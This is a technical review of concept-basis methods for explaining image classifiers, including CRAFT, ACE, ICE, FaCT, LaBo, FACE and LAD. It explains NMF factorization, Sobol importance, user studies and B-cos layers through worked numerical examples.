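# Class-specific and shared concept bases for explaining image classifiers

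## What a concept basis is, and the three choices behind it

A concept basis is a set of directions in a neural network's internal activations, each of which should stand for something a person can recognise, such as a wheel, fur or a floor. Researchers build concept bases mainly to explain image classifiers, which are networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. They can use a basis to describe the network's internal state for a photograph as amounts of wheel, yellow paint and road, and then ask how much each added to the score for "school bus". Some bases cover a single class, so each class needs its own, while others cover all classes. In some classifiers, the basis is part of the computation that produces the prediction.

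### Activations, logits and heatmaps

A classifier *f* turns an image *x* into scores through a series of layers. We can split *f* at any one layer into two functions, so that *f*(*x*) = *h*(*g*(*x*)). The first, *g*, computes the layer's output from the image, and the second, *h*, computes the scores from that output. The vector *g*(*x*) is the image's activation at that layer. A crop or region of an image also has an activation. From the activation, *h* computes one raw score per class, called the logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

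This notation follows *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method that finds concepts one class at a time. Other papers swap the letters, so comparing formulas requires knowing which half *g* is. CRAFT also requires activations that are never negative. Any layer that ends in a ReLU produces these, because a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The most familiar way to explain a prediction is a heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it affected a class's score. Fel and colleagues open with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet50, a standard network trained on the large ImageNet photo collection, classified as "shovel". The heatmap marks part of the picture but doesn't show what about that part suggested a shovel. A bright patch on someone's legs looks the same whether the network responded to the fabric, the pose or the ground behind. Their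 concept analysis offers two candidates: dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people tend to wear while clearing snow from a driveway. People named these concepts by looking at sample images, so the names could be wrong, but they give a possible account of what the network responded to as well as where.

Heatmaps are also limited in scope, as Schwalbe (2022) notes in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of the field. Each heatmap describes one image and doesn't show how the network encodes anything internally. A concept is a direction in activation space, and the same direction applies to every image run through the network.

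### Writing activations as sums of concepts

To find concepts, one collects the activations of *n* images or image regions and stacks them as the rows of a table *A*. If each activation has *p* numbers, *A* has *n* rows and *p* columns. The aim is to approximate this table by a product of two others:

*A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ

Each of the *r* columns of *W* is a concept, a vector of *p* numbers. Each row of *U* holds the coefficients of one image or region, the amounts of each concept in it. Together the concepts form the concept basis, also called a dictionary. "Basis" has a looser meaning here than in linear algebra, since the concepts need not be at right angles or even linearly independent, and there may be more than *p* of them.

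An invented example with four-number activations and two concepts shows the arithmetic. Let "wheel" be the direction (2, 0, 1, 0) and "yellow" the direction (0, 3, 1, 0), and suppose a photograph of a bus has the activation (6, 3, 4, 1). Three parts wheel and one part yellow give

3 × (2, 0, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 3, 1, 0) = (6, 3, 4, 0).

The coefficients are 3 and 1, and no other amounts of wheel and yellow come closer to the activation. The last entry of the activation, a 1, is left over because both concepts are 0 there.

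Methods for finding *U* and *W* nearly all minimise the squared size of what is left over, and differ in the constraints they add. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, set out the family:

- K-means clustering allows each activation exactly one concept.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concepts to be at right angles and permits negative amounts.
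- Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) keeps every entry of both *U* and *W* at zero or above, so that concepts can only add to one another and never cancel.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that reads an activation, picks a few members of a large learned dictionary and rebuilds the activation from them.

The approximation can be rough. The same paper applied the first three methods to the second-to-last layer of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. On ResNet50, the relative error (roughly the size of what the approximation misses divided by the size of the original activations) was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means. NMF reconstructs the activations slightly less accurately than PCA, but Fel and Boutin's team still prefer it because sums without cancellation tend to break an image into parts that people can name.

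There is also no single correct dictionary. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well, and that small changes to an SAE's size, sparsity or starting point produce very different concepts with similar error. They describe what a dictionary can express as a cone, the set of all vectors formed by adding its concepts in non-negative amounts. In the bus example, the cone contains (6, 3, 4, 0) but not (6, 3, 4, 1). In their account, CRAFT, SAEs and classifiers trained on human-labelled concepts all select such a cone, but by different criteria. PCA fits this description less well because it allows negative amounts. If the methods have this much in common, the interesting differences are in how people set them up and use the results.

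The last step is to link concepts to scores. Suppose *h* is a single linear layer that computes the "school bus" logit by weighting the four activation numbers by 0.5, 2, 1 and 1. The full activation (6, 3, 4, 1) then gives a logit of 3 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 14. Each unit of wheel adds 2 to the logit and each unit of yellow adds 7, so wheel contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and yellow contributes 1 × 7 = 7. The remaining 1 comes from the part of the activation that no concept covers. When *h* has several layers, the logit is no longer a simple weighted sum. CRAFT then estimates each concept's importance from how the output varies as the coefficients vary, while the FaCT classifier, described below, uses special layers that keep the sum exact.

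### Three choices

Anyone who builds a concept basis chooses, explicitly or not, which images each concept comes from, which concepts can count towards each class, and whether the classifier itself uses the concepts in its computation.

**Which images a concept is learned from.** The rows of *A* can come from one class or from all of them. In CRAFT they come from images that the model *predicts* to be of one class, including mistakes. Fel and colleagues stress this in the CRAFT paper because a sample of only correctly classified images would hide the failures one most wants to explain. Because each factorization covers one class, all its concepts can describe variety within that class, such as the engine, the blade and the surrounding vegetation in images of chain saws. But a "wheel" found for buses and a "wheel" found for bicycles are separate vectors from separate runs, with no link between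 them. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) objects that this gives a limited view of how a model shares concepts across classes. Its classifier uses one SAE dictionary for all of ImageNet, so a wheel in a bus and a wheel in a bicycle can share an entry.

**Which concepts a class's score may use.** A class's score can use every concept in a pool or only those on the class's own list. If *c*ₖ is the strength of concept *k* in an image and *w*ᵧₖ is its weight for class *y*, the logit of *y* is the sum of *w*ᵧₖ*c*ₖ over either the whole pool or *y*'s list. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue for class-specific lists in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space*. A classifier that can use every concept may learn to recognise a tiger by the jungle around it. Leaving "jungle" off the tiger's list prevents this, but only if the classifier computes its score from the list. If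 the list is instead part of an explanation of an already trained network, the network may still rely on the jungle while the explanation omits it.

One choice is whether the prediction passes through the concepts. A post hoc explanation is fitted to a finished model, which still computes its logits from the original activations. The concepts only describe those activations. In a concept bottleneck, the logits depend on the image only through the concept scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the term in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They trained networks to predict ten clinical features of a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then to grade arthritis from those ten values alone.

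They test whether a bottleneck is real by changing a concept and checking whether the prediction changes. In a real bottleneck, a radiologist who sees that a "bone spur" is an artefact can correct its value, and the grade updates to match. A network that predicts both concepts and grades from the same inner layer fails the test, because overwriting its concept outputs doesn't change the grade. A network that grades from the concepts and the raw image together fails in part, because the image can affect the grade without going through the concepts.

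In the bus example, a post hoc explanation accounts for 13 points of the model's logit of 14 and leaves the logit unchanged. A bottleneck built from the same two concepts outputs 13, and deleting the wheel lowers that to 7. The two concepts now explain the output exactly, but the bottleneck is a slightly different classifier from the original, and for some images the missing point will change the answer. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) write that post hoc methods have the advantage of placing no constraints on the model, but that nothing guarantees they represent its reasoning.

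Even with a bottleneck, the step from pixels to concept scores usually remains an ordinary, opaque network. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred papers on bottlenecks, describes a second problem. When the concepts do not hold all the information the task needs, the rest may be lost, which lowers accuracy, or it may leak into the concept scores, which then carry information that their names do not suggest.

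The factorization method does not determine any of this. For example, an SAE can describe a finished network from outside, or a designer can insert it into the network so that later layers receive only its reconstruction of the activation, as in FaCT. In one of FaCT's examples, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the sum that the network computes as its "school bus" logit.

The table sets CRAFT and FaCT beside LaBo, the classifier that Yang and colleagues built from text.

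| Method | What each concept is learned from | Concepts a class's score may use | Prediction passes through the concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | Images the model assigns to one class | That class's own, in the explanation only | No, post hoc |
| FaCT | Images of all classes | All | Yes |
| LaBo | Text written about one class | All | Yes |

### Two labels for one classifier

LaBo is the awkward row, and two later papers have sorted it in opposite ways.

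Yang and colleagues generated their concepts by asking the language model GPT-3 to describe each class ("describe what the axolotl looks like"). They collected 500 sentences per class, split them into short phrases and removed the class names, then kept a fixed number of phrases for each class, 50 by default. CLIP, a model that maps pictures and text into the same space, turns each phrase into a vector, and an image's score for that concept is how well its own vector matches the phrase's. Training images don't supply the concepts and only help choose which phrases to keep. This selection uses images of every class, because it favours phrases that match one class and few others.

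Each class is handled separately until the lists are pooled. With ten classes, the pool holds 500 phrases, and the final layer learns a weight for each pair of class and phrase. A phrase starts with a higher weight for the class it came from, but training can raise or lower any weight. The normalisation formula never produces an exact zero, so every phrase counts at least slightly towards every class.

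In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) classify LaBo as having independent, class-specific concept pools. They object that such pools duplicate concepts. In their example, "two wings" suits both airplanes and birds, so a method that writes each class's list separately will include the phrase twice. Zhang and colleagues instead classify LaBo as having a *class-shared* concept space, and object that its final layer can count any concept in the pool in favor of a class.

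Both descriptions of LaBo are accurate. Zhao and colleagues classify it by where its concepts come from, and Zhang and colleagues by which concepts a score may use. "Class-specific" can describe either. Origin does not fully determine Zhao and colleagues' classification, however. They count Label-free CBM, another language-based classifier, as globally shared, although GPT-3 also writes its concepts class by class. The difference is that Label-free CBM's designers remove duplicates from the pooled list.

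The confusion affects how one reads evidence, because a bad phrase and a phrase from the wrong class are separate faults with different remedies. Zhang and colleagues print the phrases that LaBo weights most heavily for various classes, as examples of what goes wrong in a shared space. One phrase for the Boeing 707-320 is "tristar-shaped tail", which looks taken from a different airliner, and a short list per class might well have kept it out. One for the Boeing 727-200 is "delivered to federal express in 1986", which is useless for recognising an aircraft in a photograph. But it reads like a sentence GPT-3 wrote about the 727 itself, and if so, confining the class to its own list would not have removed it. Their own classifier does confine each class to its own descriptions, yet for baby back ribs it gives a high weight to the side dishes of coleslaw and baked beans.

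Comparisons between CRAFT and FaCT need the same care because the two methods differ in every column of the table. If one does better on a test, that result alone doesn't show that sharing concepts across classes made the difference. The cause might instead be the images, the concepts each class is allowed to use, or the fact that only one of the two classifiers computes with its concepts. The rest of this report covers the advantages and disadvantages of each choice separately, as far as the evidence allows.

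## Finding concepts one class at a time

CRAFT builds a separate concept basis for each class it explains. It collects the images that a network assigns to one class, cuts them into crops and factorizes the crops' activations. It then ranks the resulting concepts by their effect on the class's score and marks where each one appears in an image. Two earlier methods, ACE and ICE, also worked class by class, and much of CRAFT is designed to address their weaknesses.

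### ACE and ICE

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, which divides each photograph of a class three times, into 15, 50 and 80 patches of similar pixels, so that textures, parts and whole objects can each fill a patch. It enlarges every patch to the network's input size, records the network's activation and groups the activations with K-means. After removing outliers, it treats each cluster as a concept. ACE ranks the concepts by an older measure, TCAV, which is the share of the class's images whose class score rises when the activation is moved slightly in the concept's direction. For the ImageNet class "basketball", the top concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then checked 50 training photographs of the class and found a jersey in 48.

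The CRAFT paper lists several faults in this procedure. A patch can belong to only one cluster, the plain filling around a patch may affect the network, and it is unknown how much information is lost by discarding outliers.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which replaces ACE's clustering with NMF. A convolutional network's last layers produce a grid of activations for each image, with one vector per position, and ICE makes each vector a row of the table *A*. Multiplying the factors back together gives approximate activations. Users can feed these to the rest of the network and count how often the prediction stays the same, a check that ACE doesn't offer.

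Fel and colleagues object that ICE ties concepts to positions, so that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom become two concepts. This is doubtful because, in ICE's formula, all positions share one set of concepts and equal activations get equal coefficients wherever they occur. A clearer difference is that each row in CRAFT describes a crop that the network has processed as a separate picture, while each row in ICE describes one cell of a grid.

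### From images to coefficients

To explain class *y*, CRAFT gathers the images that the network classifies as *y*, {*x*ᵢ : *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*}, whatever their true labels. The collection for "shovel" therefore includes images misclassified as shovels and excludes shovels misclassified as something else.

Next, CRAFT takes random crops of these images and resizes them to full size. Fel and colleagues prefer crops to ACE's cut-out patches because modern networks train on cropped and mixed images anyway, so a crop is a familiar kind of input. The first half of the network, *g*, turns each crop into a grid of activations, and averaging over the grid leaves one vector of *p* numbers. These vectors are the rows of *A*. NMF then solves

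min over *U* ≥ 0, *W* ≥ 0 of ½‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖²

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, but each half of the problem is easy. With *W* fixed, the best *U* is the solution of a convex problem, and the same holds the other way round, so the solver alternates between the two until the error stops falling.

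NMF may reach a different solution from a different starting point. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a unique solution is not guaranteed, though their results varied little between runs. Their later unifying study measured a similar kind of variation by extracting concepts from different subsets of a class's images and matching them up. On ResNet50, NMF had an instability score of 0.14, compared with 0.08 for K-means and 0.38 for PCA.

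Once *W* is fixed, CRAFT can describe any image *x*, including one that played no part in the factorization, by non-negative least squares:

min over *u* ≥ 0 of ½‖*g*(*x*) − *uW*ᵀ‖²

The earlier bus example was a problem of this kind. The input was the activation (6, 3, 4, 1), and the answer was three parts wheel and one part yellow.

The reader has to interpret each concept by looking at the crops with the largest coefficients for it. Among the concepts for "chain saw", the authors recognised a human head, jeans and a tree trunk, as well as the parts of the saw and the vegetation mentioned earlier. To check that such concepts come from what the network learned, they ran the procedure on a ResNet50 with random weights. The concepts for "chain saw" then mostly grouped crops by colour.

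### Splitting a concept nobody can name

Some concepts mix several features together. Fel and colleagues attribute this to how a classifier learns to separate classes. By the final layer, it has pulled the images of each class together and blended features that were distinct a few layers earlier.

When a concept *j* is unclear, CRAFT returns to an earlier layer. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients *U*ᵢⱼ, computes their activations at that layer, and runs NMF again on those activations alone. The new directions are sub-concepts of *j*, which CRAFT can split again in the same way. This recursion is the R in CRAFT's full name, Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization.

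Seventy-three volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning, compared sub-concepts with ordinary concepts in two tasks. In the first, they saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that came from a different concept, which guessing would achieve 20% of the time. The machine learning group succeeded in 70.2% of trials with ordinary concepts and 74.8% with sub-concepts, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.18). The other volunteers succeeded in 61.1% with ordinary concepts and 67.0% with sub-concepts (*p* = 0.043). In the second task, people saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with its sub-concept or with the parent concept, and about three quarters of the choices in both groups went to the sub-concept. This is weaker evidence for splitting concepts than it looks, because a sub-concept is a narrower selection and its examples will tend to resemble any one member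 more closely. Splitting helps somewhat, but the original concepts were already fairly coherent.

### Ranking concepts by Sobol indices

A concept that helps rebuild the activations may have no effect on the prediction. Grass can fill the background of every St Bernard photograph without the network using it to recognise the dog. CRAFT therefore measures importance separately, using sensitivity analysis, the study of which inputs cause a system's output to vary.

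The procedure turns each concept up and down at random. It multiplies the *r* coefficients by random numbers *M*₁, …, *M*ᵣ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and records the class's score:

*Y* = *h*((*U* ⊙ *M*)*W*ᵀ)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The total Sobol index of concept *i* is

*S*ᵢᵀ = E[Var(*Y* | all *M* except *M*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*).

This means holding every other concept fixed, measuring how much the score varies when only concept *i* changes, averaging that variation over the settings of the other concepts, and dividing by the score's total variance.

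In the bus example, wheel contributed 6 to the "school bus" logit and yellow contributed 7. Multiplying each contribution by a random number gives the score *Y* = 6*M*₁ + 7*M*₂. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so wheel accounts for a variance of 36/12 = 3 and yellow for 49/12 ≈ 4.08. Dividing each variance by their sum gives indices of 0.42 and 0.58.

Now suppose the two concepts raise the output only in combination, so that *Y* = 13*M*₁*M*₂. Changing the wheel concept has no effect when yellow is absent and a large effect when it is present. The first-order index, the share of variance a concept explains by itself, is 3/7 for wheel and 3/7 for yellow. The remaining 1/7 comes from their interaction. Each concept's total index includes this shared part, so both are 4/7. Total indices can thus add up to more than 1, and a gap between a concept's first-order and total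 index indicates that it interacts with others.

The Sobol index has no sign, so if yellow lowered the score by 7 instead of raising it, its index would still be 0.58. The index also squares contributions. Concepts that add 2 and 6 to a logit supply a quarter and three quarters of the sum, but their indices are 0.1 and 0.9. A bar chart of Sobol indices therefore makes the leading concept look more dominant than it is, and does not show whether that concept counts for or against the class.

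Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, had already used these indices to rank regions of an image, and CRAFT applies the method to concepts. The indices have no sign, so the 2021 paper proposes removing an item and checking whether the score falls or rises. Its estimator uses two tables of *N* random masks, swapping one column at a time from the second table into the first. The total index of *i* is half the average squared change in the score when column *i* is swapped, divided by the variance of the score. Computing all first-order and total indices takes *N*(*r* + 2) evaluations. With 25 concepts and *N* = 32, the setting in the unifying study, that is 864 runs of *h* per image, and the total grows with the number of concepts.

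CRAFT compares this Sobol ranking with ACE's TCAV ranking by removing concepts from the reconstructed activations, starting with the most important, and measuring how quickly the class's logit falls. It also does the reverse, adding concepts to an empty activation. Over 100,000 ImageNet images and five repetitions, the logit fell and recovered faster in the Sobol order than in the TCAV order.

### Finding the concept in the picture

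A coefficient measures how much "wheel" is present, but not where. To draw a heatmap for one concept, most attribution methods use how the coefficient changes when a pixel changes. The network's derivatives give the effect of pixels on activations, but the effect of activations on coefficients, ∂*U*/∂*A*, is harder to get because the coefficients come from a solver rather than a formula. Approximately inverting *W* would give a formula, but it would ignore the requirement that coefficients be nonnegative.

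CRAFT uses implicit differentiation. At the solution, a fixed set of conditions *F* = 0 holds: roughly, each coefficient is either zero or at a point where changing it slightly would not reduce the error. If the activation shifts a little, the solution must shift so that the conditions still hold. That requirement gives

∂(solution)/∂*A* = −(∂₁*F*)⁻¹ ∂₂*F*

where ∂₁ and ∂₂ are derivatives with respect to the solution and to *A*. Nobody has to trace the derivative back through the solver's many steps.

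For the bus, with *W* held fixed and both coefficients above zero, the wheel coefficient changes by 20/49 ≈ 0.41 for each unit added to the first activation number, by −3/49 for the second, by 9/49 for the third and not at all for the fourth. The second rate is negative because extra activation there raises the yellow coefficient, so yellow accounts for more of the third number and leaves less for the wheel. Combining these rates with the network's derivatives through the chain rule gives a heatmap for "wheel" alone, and standard tools such as Grad-CAM then work on concepts as they do on classes.

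### What the shovel basis shows, and what it cannot

The astronaut photograph from the previous section illustrates these steps. The basis for "shovel" comes from crops of images the network classifies as "shovel", which mostly show shovels, the ground they dig in and the people who use them. Least squares expresses the astronaut photograph in this basis, the importance scores pick out "dirt" and "ski pants", and the concept maps show where these two concepts appear in the photograph.

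The "ski pants" concept suggests that this mistake is part of a broader pattern in which the network uses winter clothing as evidence for a shovel. An engineer could test this by collecting pictures of people in ski pants with no shovel.

But the basis is also limited to concepts from one class. A basis learned from shovel images is unlikely to include a spacesuit, so least squares represents the astronaut's legs with the nearest shovel concept. Fel and colleagues think the training images probably included no astronaut's trousers, in which case "ski pants" may be a fair description of how the network represented them. If the network did have a separate direction for spacesuits, this basis would not show it. The explanation also covers only the "shovel" score, not what the network computed for the other classes.

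### What the user has to choose

CRAFT's users set the layer, the number of concepts and the crop size.

The choice of layer determines what kinds of concepts can be found. The ACE paper compared several layers of its network and found that earlier ones were better at grouping textures and colours, and later ones at grouping objects. If the layer is too early, the concepts are just edges, colours and surfaces. A layer that is too late gives concepts whose top crops have nothing visible in common, which is the problem recursion is meant to handle. The unifying study supports the usual practice of using a late layer for the first factorization. It compared the blocks of a ResNet50 and found that reconstruction, stability and importance scores were generally best in the last one.

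*CRAFT* used 25 concepts in all its experiments. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025), which uses a modified form of NMF, varied the number from 5 to 50. Its faithfulness scores on ImageNet and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, rose steeply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off. With too few concepts, the reconstruction loses information the classifier uses, and the classifier's predictions start to differ from the original ones. Too many concepts make a long list that may show the same part of an object several times in slightly different crops.

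A crop that covers most of the photograph contains the engine, blade and hands at once, so concepts come out as whole scenes. A very small crop, enlarged to full size, becomes a blurred texture of a kind rare in the network's training data. ACE used three patch sizes together, which avoided the need to choose a single size.

One way to catch several of these errors is to feed *UW*ᵀ to *h* in place of the true activations and count how many predictions change. Bhusal and colleagues did this with ResNet-34 on images it had classified correctly. With CRAFT's concepts, only 40% of the images in the COCO class "train" kept their prediction. Any explanation of that class using those concepts therefore describes a computation whose prediction often differs from the network's.

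### Whether the explanations help people

The CRAFT paper also reports a test of usefulness, using a protocol from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). The protocol assumes that someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. The earlier study tested 1,150 people in three scenarios and found that the usefulness of heatmaps varied widely from one scenario to another.

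Participants recruited online completed three sessions. In each session, they studied five images with the model's prediction and an explanation, then guessed the model's prediction for seven new images without an explanation. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations gave no benefit. ACE and the versions of CRAFT each had between 22 and 32 participants per scenario. One version of CRAFT showed only the class's concepts, without the maps that locate them in each image.

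| Explanation | Husky or wolf (a biased model) | Leaves (a task hard for non-experts) | Kit fox or red fox (complex failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

In the first scenario, people with CRAFT correctly predicted 97.3% of the model's answers by the second session, compared with 66.2% for people without explanations. In the leaves scenario, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmap is 0.02, which is too small to mean much with groups of this size.

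On the foxes, people who saw CRAFT's concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. Their accuracy was 56.5%, 50.6% and 49.4% in the three sessions, close to chance for two possible answers, while the baseline group stayed around 60%. The paper reports that no method beat the baseline there, which is true but understates how poorly CRAFT did.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that collects this line of work, offers two hypotheses for why heatmaps fail in hard cases. The first is that heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses but not what it detects there, which CRAFT was built to show. The second is that networks do not reason as people do. Adding the information missing from heatmaps was enough to expose a simple bias but not enough on the foxes, so the first hypothesis cannot be the full explanation.

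### A simpler ranking at the last layer

*A Holistic Approach* appeared a year after CRAFT and shares several authors with it. It treats ACE, ICE and CRAFT as variants of one procedure, which learns a dictionary and then applies an attribution method to the coefficients instead of the pixels. TCAV and Sobol indices are then two of many possible attribution methods, and one can ask which is best.

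At the penultimate layer, each concept's contribution to the class score can be computed exactly. The logit there is a weighted sum of the activations, so concept *i* adds *u*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ · *q*), where *w*ᵢ is the concept's vector and *q* holds the final layer's weights for the class. Fel and colleagues prove that ranking concepts by these contributions is optimal for the deletion and insertion tests, and for a third test that checks whether the importance of a random group of concepts matches the change in the score when the group is removed. Four attribution methods are optimal on all three tests: Occlusion, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and RISE. Occlusion, the simplest, deletes a concept and records the drop in the score.

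The list does not include the raw gradient, which TCAV uses. This gradient is *w*ᵢ · *q*, which does not depend on how much of the concept is present. For the bus, it is 2 for wheel and 7 for yellow in every photograph. In a photograph with five parts wheel and one part yellow, wheel contributes more (10 against 7), but the gradient still ranks yellow first.

Sobol indices are also missing, and the worked example shows why. For a weighted sum, they are proportional to the square of each concept's contribution. They rank concepts correctly as long as every concept supports the class, but a concept that counts heavily against the class will also rank near the top. CRAFT's sampling therefore has no benefit at the penultimate layer, where one multiplication per concept gives a better answer and keeps the sign. Sampling can still be worth the extra computation at earlier layers, where concepts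 interact and the theorems do not apply.

One can also use the importance scores for each concept in each image to sort a class's images by the reason for their classification. A strategic cluster graph groups images with similar scores and colours each by its top concept. It is accompanied by each concept's prevalence, which is how often the concept ranks first, and its reliability, which is the classifier's accuracy on the images where it does.

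For "lemon", the texture of the peel is the top concept in 90% of images. "Pile of round, yellow objects" is the top concept in far fewer, and only 40% of the images that depend on it are classified correctly. The same concepts explain some of the images misclassified as lemons, such as an orange, because of its peel, and a cathedral roof, because it is shaped like a lemon wedge. This breakdown is more useful for debugging than a single ranking for the class because it separates the mistakes by cause. The graphs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes are on the authors' website, Lens.

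### Keeping the predictions, and naming the concepts

Two weaknesses of CRAFT remained. Its reconstruction could change the prediction, as with the trains, and a person had to name every concept.

FACE, the method of Bhusal and colleagues, deals with the first. It adds a penalty to the NMF objective:

½‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖² + *λ* · KL(*h*(*A*) ‖ *h*(*UW*ᵀ))

The KL divergence measures how much the class probabilities computed from the reconstruction differ from the original ones, and *λ* sets the weight of this term. Plain NMF has no such term, and a small error in the activations can change the prediction a lot if it lies in a direction to which *h* is sensitive. On ten ImageNet classes, for example, ICE had a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT (0.296 against 0.451), but its probabilities differed more from the network's (0.359 against 0.240). FACE had the highest reconstruction error of the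 three and the smallest difference in probabilities (0.220).

The change also affects which concepts appear in the explanation. For rabbits, CRAFT's top concept is the head, while FACE's is the fur on the body. Bhusal and colleagues consider FACE's concepts closer to what the network uses, but they ran no study with people, so it is unclear whether these concepts are as easy to recognise as CRAFT's.

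Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, address the second weakness with Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which starts with the concept names. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" for an electric guitar. Filters remove the class's own name and near-duplicates. CLIP, which compares pictures with text, then scores every phrase at every position of a grid on each photograph. LAD draws a small red circle at each position to direct CLIP there.

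These scores form a table *S*, with a row for each position and a column for each phrase. LAD uses it where NMF would use the unknown *U*, and solves only for the concepts:

min over *W* ≥ 0 of ½‖*A* − *SW*ᵀ‖²

Column *k* of *W* is then the direction in the classifier's activation space that best corresponds to phrase *k*. With *S* fixed, the problem is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, as it can with NMF. For a new image, LAD finds the coefficients by non-negative least squares, as CRAFT does, and no longer needs CLIP.

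Akash and colleagues compared the four methods with 25 concepts each, on a ResNet34 for 500 ImageNet classes and a ResNet50 for 364 scene classes from Places365. "Predictions kept" is the share of predictions that stay the same after reconstruction. Insertion is high when adding a few top concepts restores the prediction, and deletion is high when removing them destroys it.

| Method | ImageNet: predictions kept | Insertion | Deletion | Places365: predictions kept | Insertion | Deletion |
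|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.995 | 0.887 | 0.631 |
| CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.994 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| LAD | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.880 |

CRAFT keeps 97.6% of predictions across 500 ImageNet classes, so the trains were an unusually bad case. LAD is best at restoring a prediction, and FACE is best at destroying one. Akash and colleagues explain that FACE destroys predictions best because it can use any direction that matters to the classifier, whether or not the direction can be named, while LAD can use only directions that match a phrase on the list. On photographs of the retina, where signs of disease are small and local, LAD also led on deletion, scoring 0.954 to FACE's 0.863.

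They also argue that the language contributes to the result. When they let the solver learn the coefficients instead of fixing them to CLIP's scores, deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. But that version is plain NMF on grid positions, which is nearly what ICE does, and it scores about as badly as ICE. CRAFT reaches 0.808 without language. The phrases clearly improve a factorization of grid positions, but other methods could also close much of the gap.

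High insertion and deletion scores also don't show that the names are right. They measure whether a direction matters to the classifier, and shuffling the names wouldn't change them. The evidence for the names is a set of example maps, many of them convincing. The "maple neck" maps highlight the guitar's neck in picture after picture, while FACE's leading concept highlights different parts of the guitar from one picture to the next.

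Other maps are less convincing. On photographs of skin lesions, the maps for phrases such as "irregular shape" highlighted the border and surrounding skin instead of the interior, where dermatologists find much of their evidence, and deletion dropped to 0.418. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded" marked the rock and water around a crocodile. Deletion was 0.02 for the transformer. According to the paper, this figure is not comparable with the others because the transformer's final layer reads a separate summary vector that the deletions don't change.

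## Building one basis for all classes and predicting from it

FaCT, the classifier of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, computes its predictions from concepts, whereas CRAFT uses concepts only to describe a network. The layers after FaCT's sparse autoencoder receive only the reconstructed activations, so an image can affect a logit only through the concept dictionary shared by all classes.

Many nonlinear layers may still lie between the concepts and the logits, which makes it hard to tell how much the concept "wheel" contributed to the "school bus" logit. FaCT therefore builds on B-cos networks, whose layers allow each logit to be split exactly into contributions from the concepts.

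### B-cos layers

A unit in an ordinary layer takes the dot product of its input *x* with a weight vector, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, drop the bias and usually the ReLU, and compute

output = (*v* · *x*) × |cos(*x*, *v*)|ᴮ⁻¹

where *v* is the weight vector scaled to length 1, cos(*x*, *v*) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and *B* is a number fixed before training. With *B* = 1 the unit is linear. With a larger *B*, the second factor shrinks the output when the input points away from the weights.

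With *B* = 2 and the input (3, 4), which has length 5, a unit with weights (1, 0) has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 3/5, so it outputs 3 × 3/5 = 1.8. A unit with weights (0, 1) outputs 4 × 4/5 = 3.2. The maximum output for this input is 5, and only weights of (0.6, 0.8), which point the same way as the input, reach it.

For this input, the first two units act as a matrix with rows (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). Suppose a second layer has one unit with weights (0.6, 0.8). This unit receives (1.8, 3.2), which gives a dot product of 3.64 and a cosine of 0.991, so it outputs 3.64 × 0.991 = 3.61. Multiplying the two layers' matrices gives the row (0.357, 0.635), and applying that row to the original input gives the same output, 0.357 × 3 + 0.635 × 4 = 3.61.

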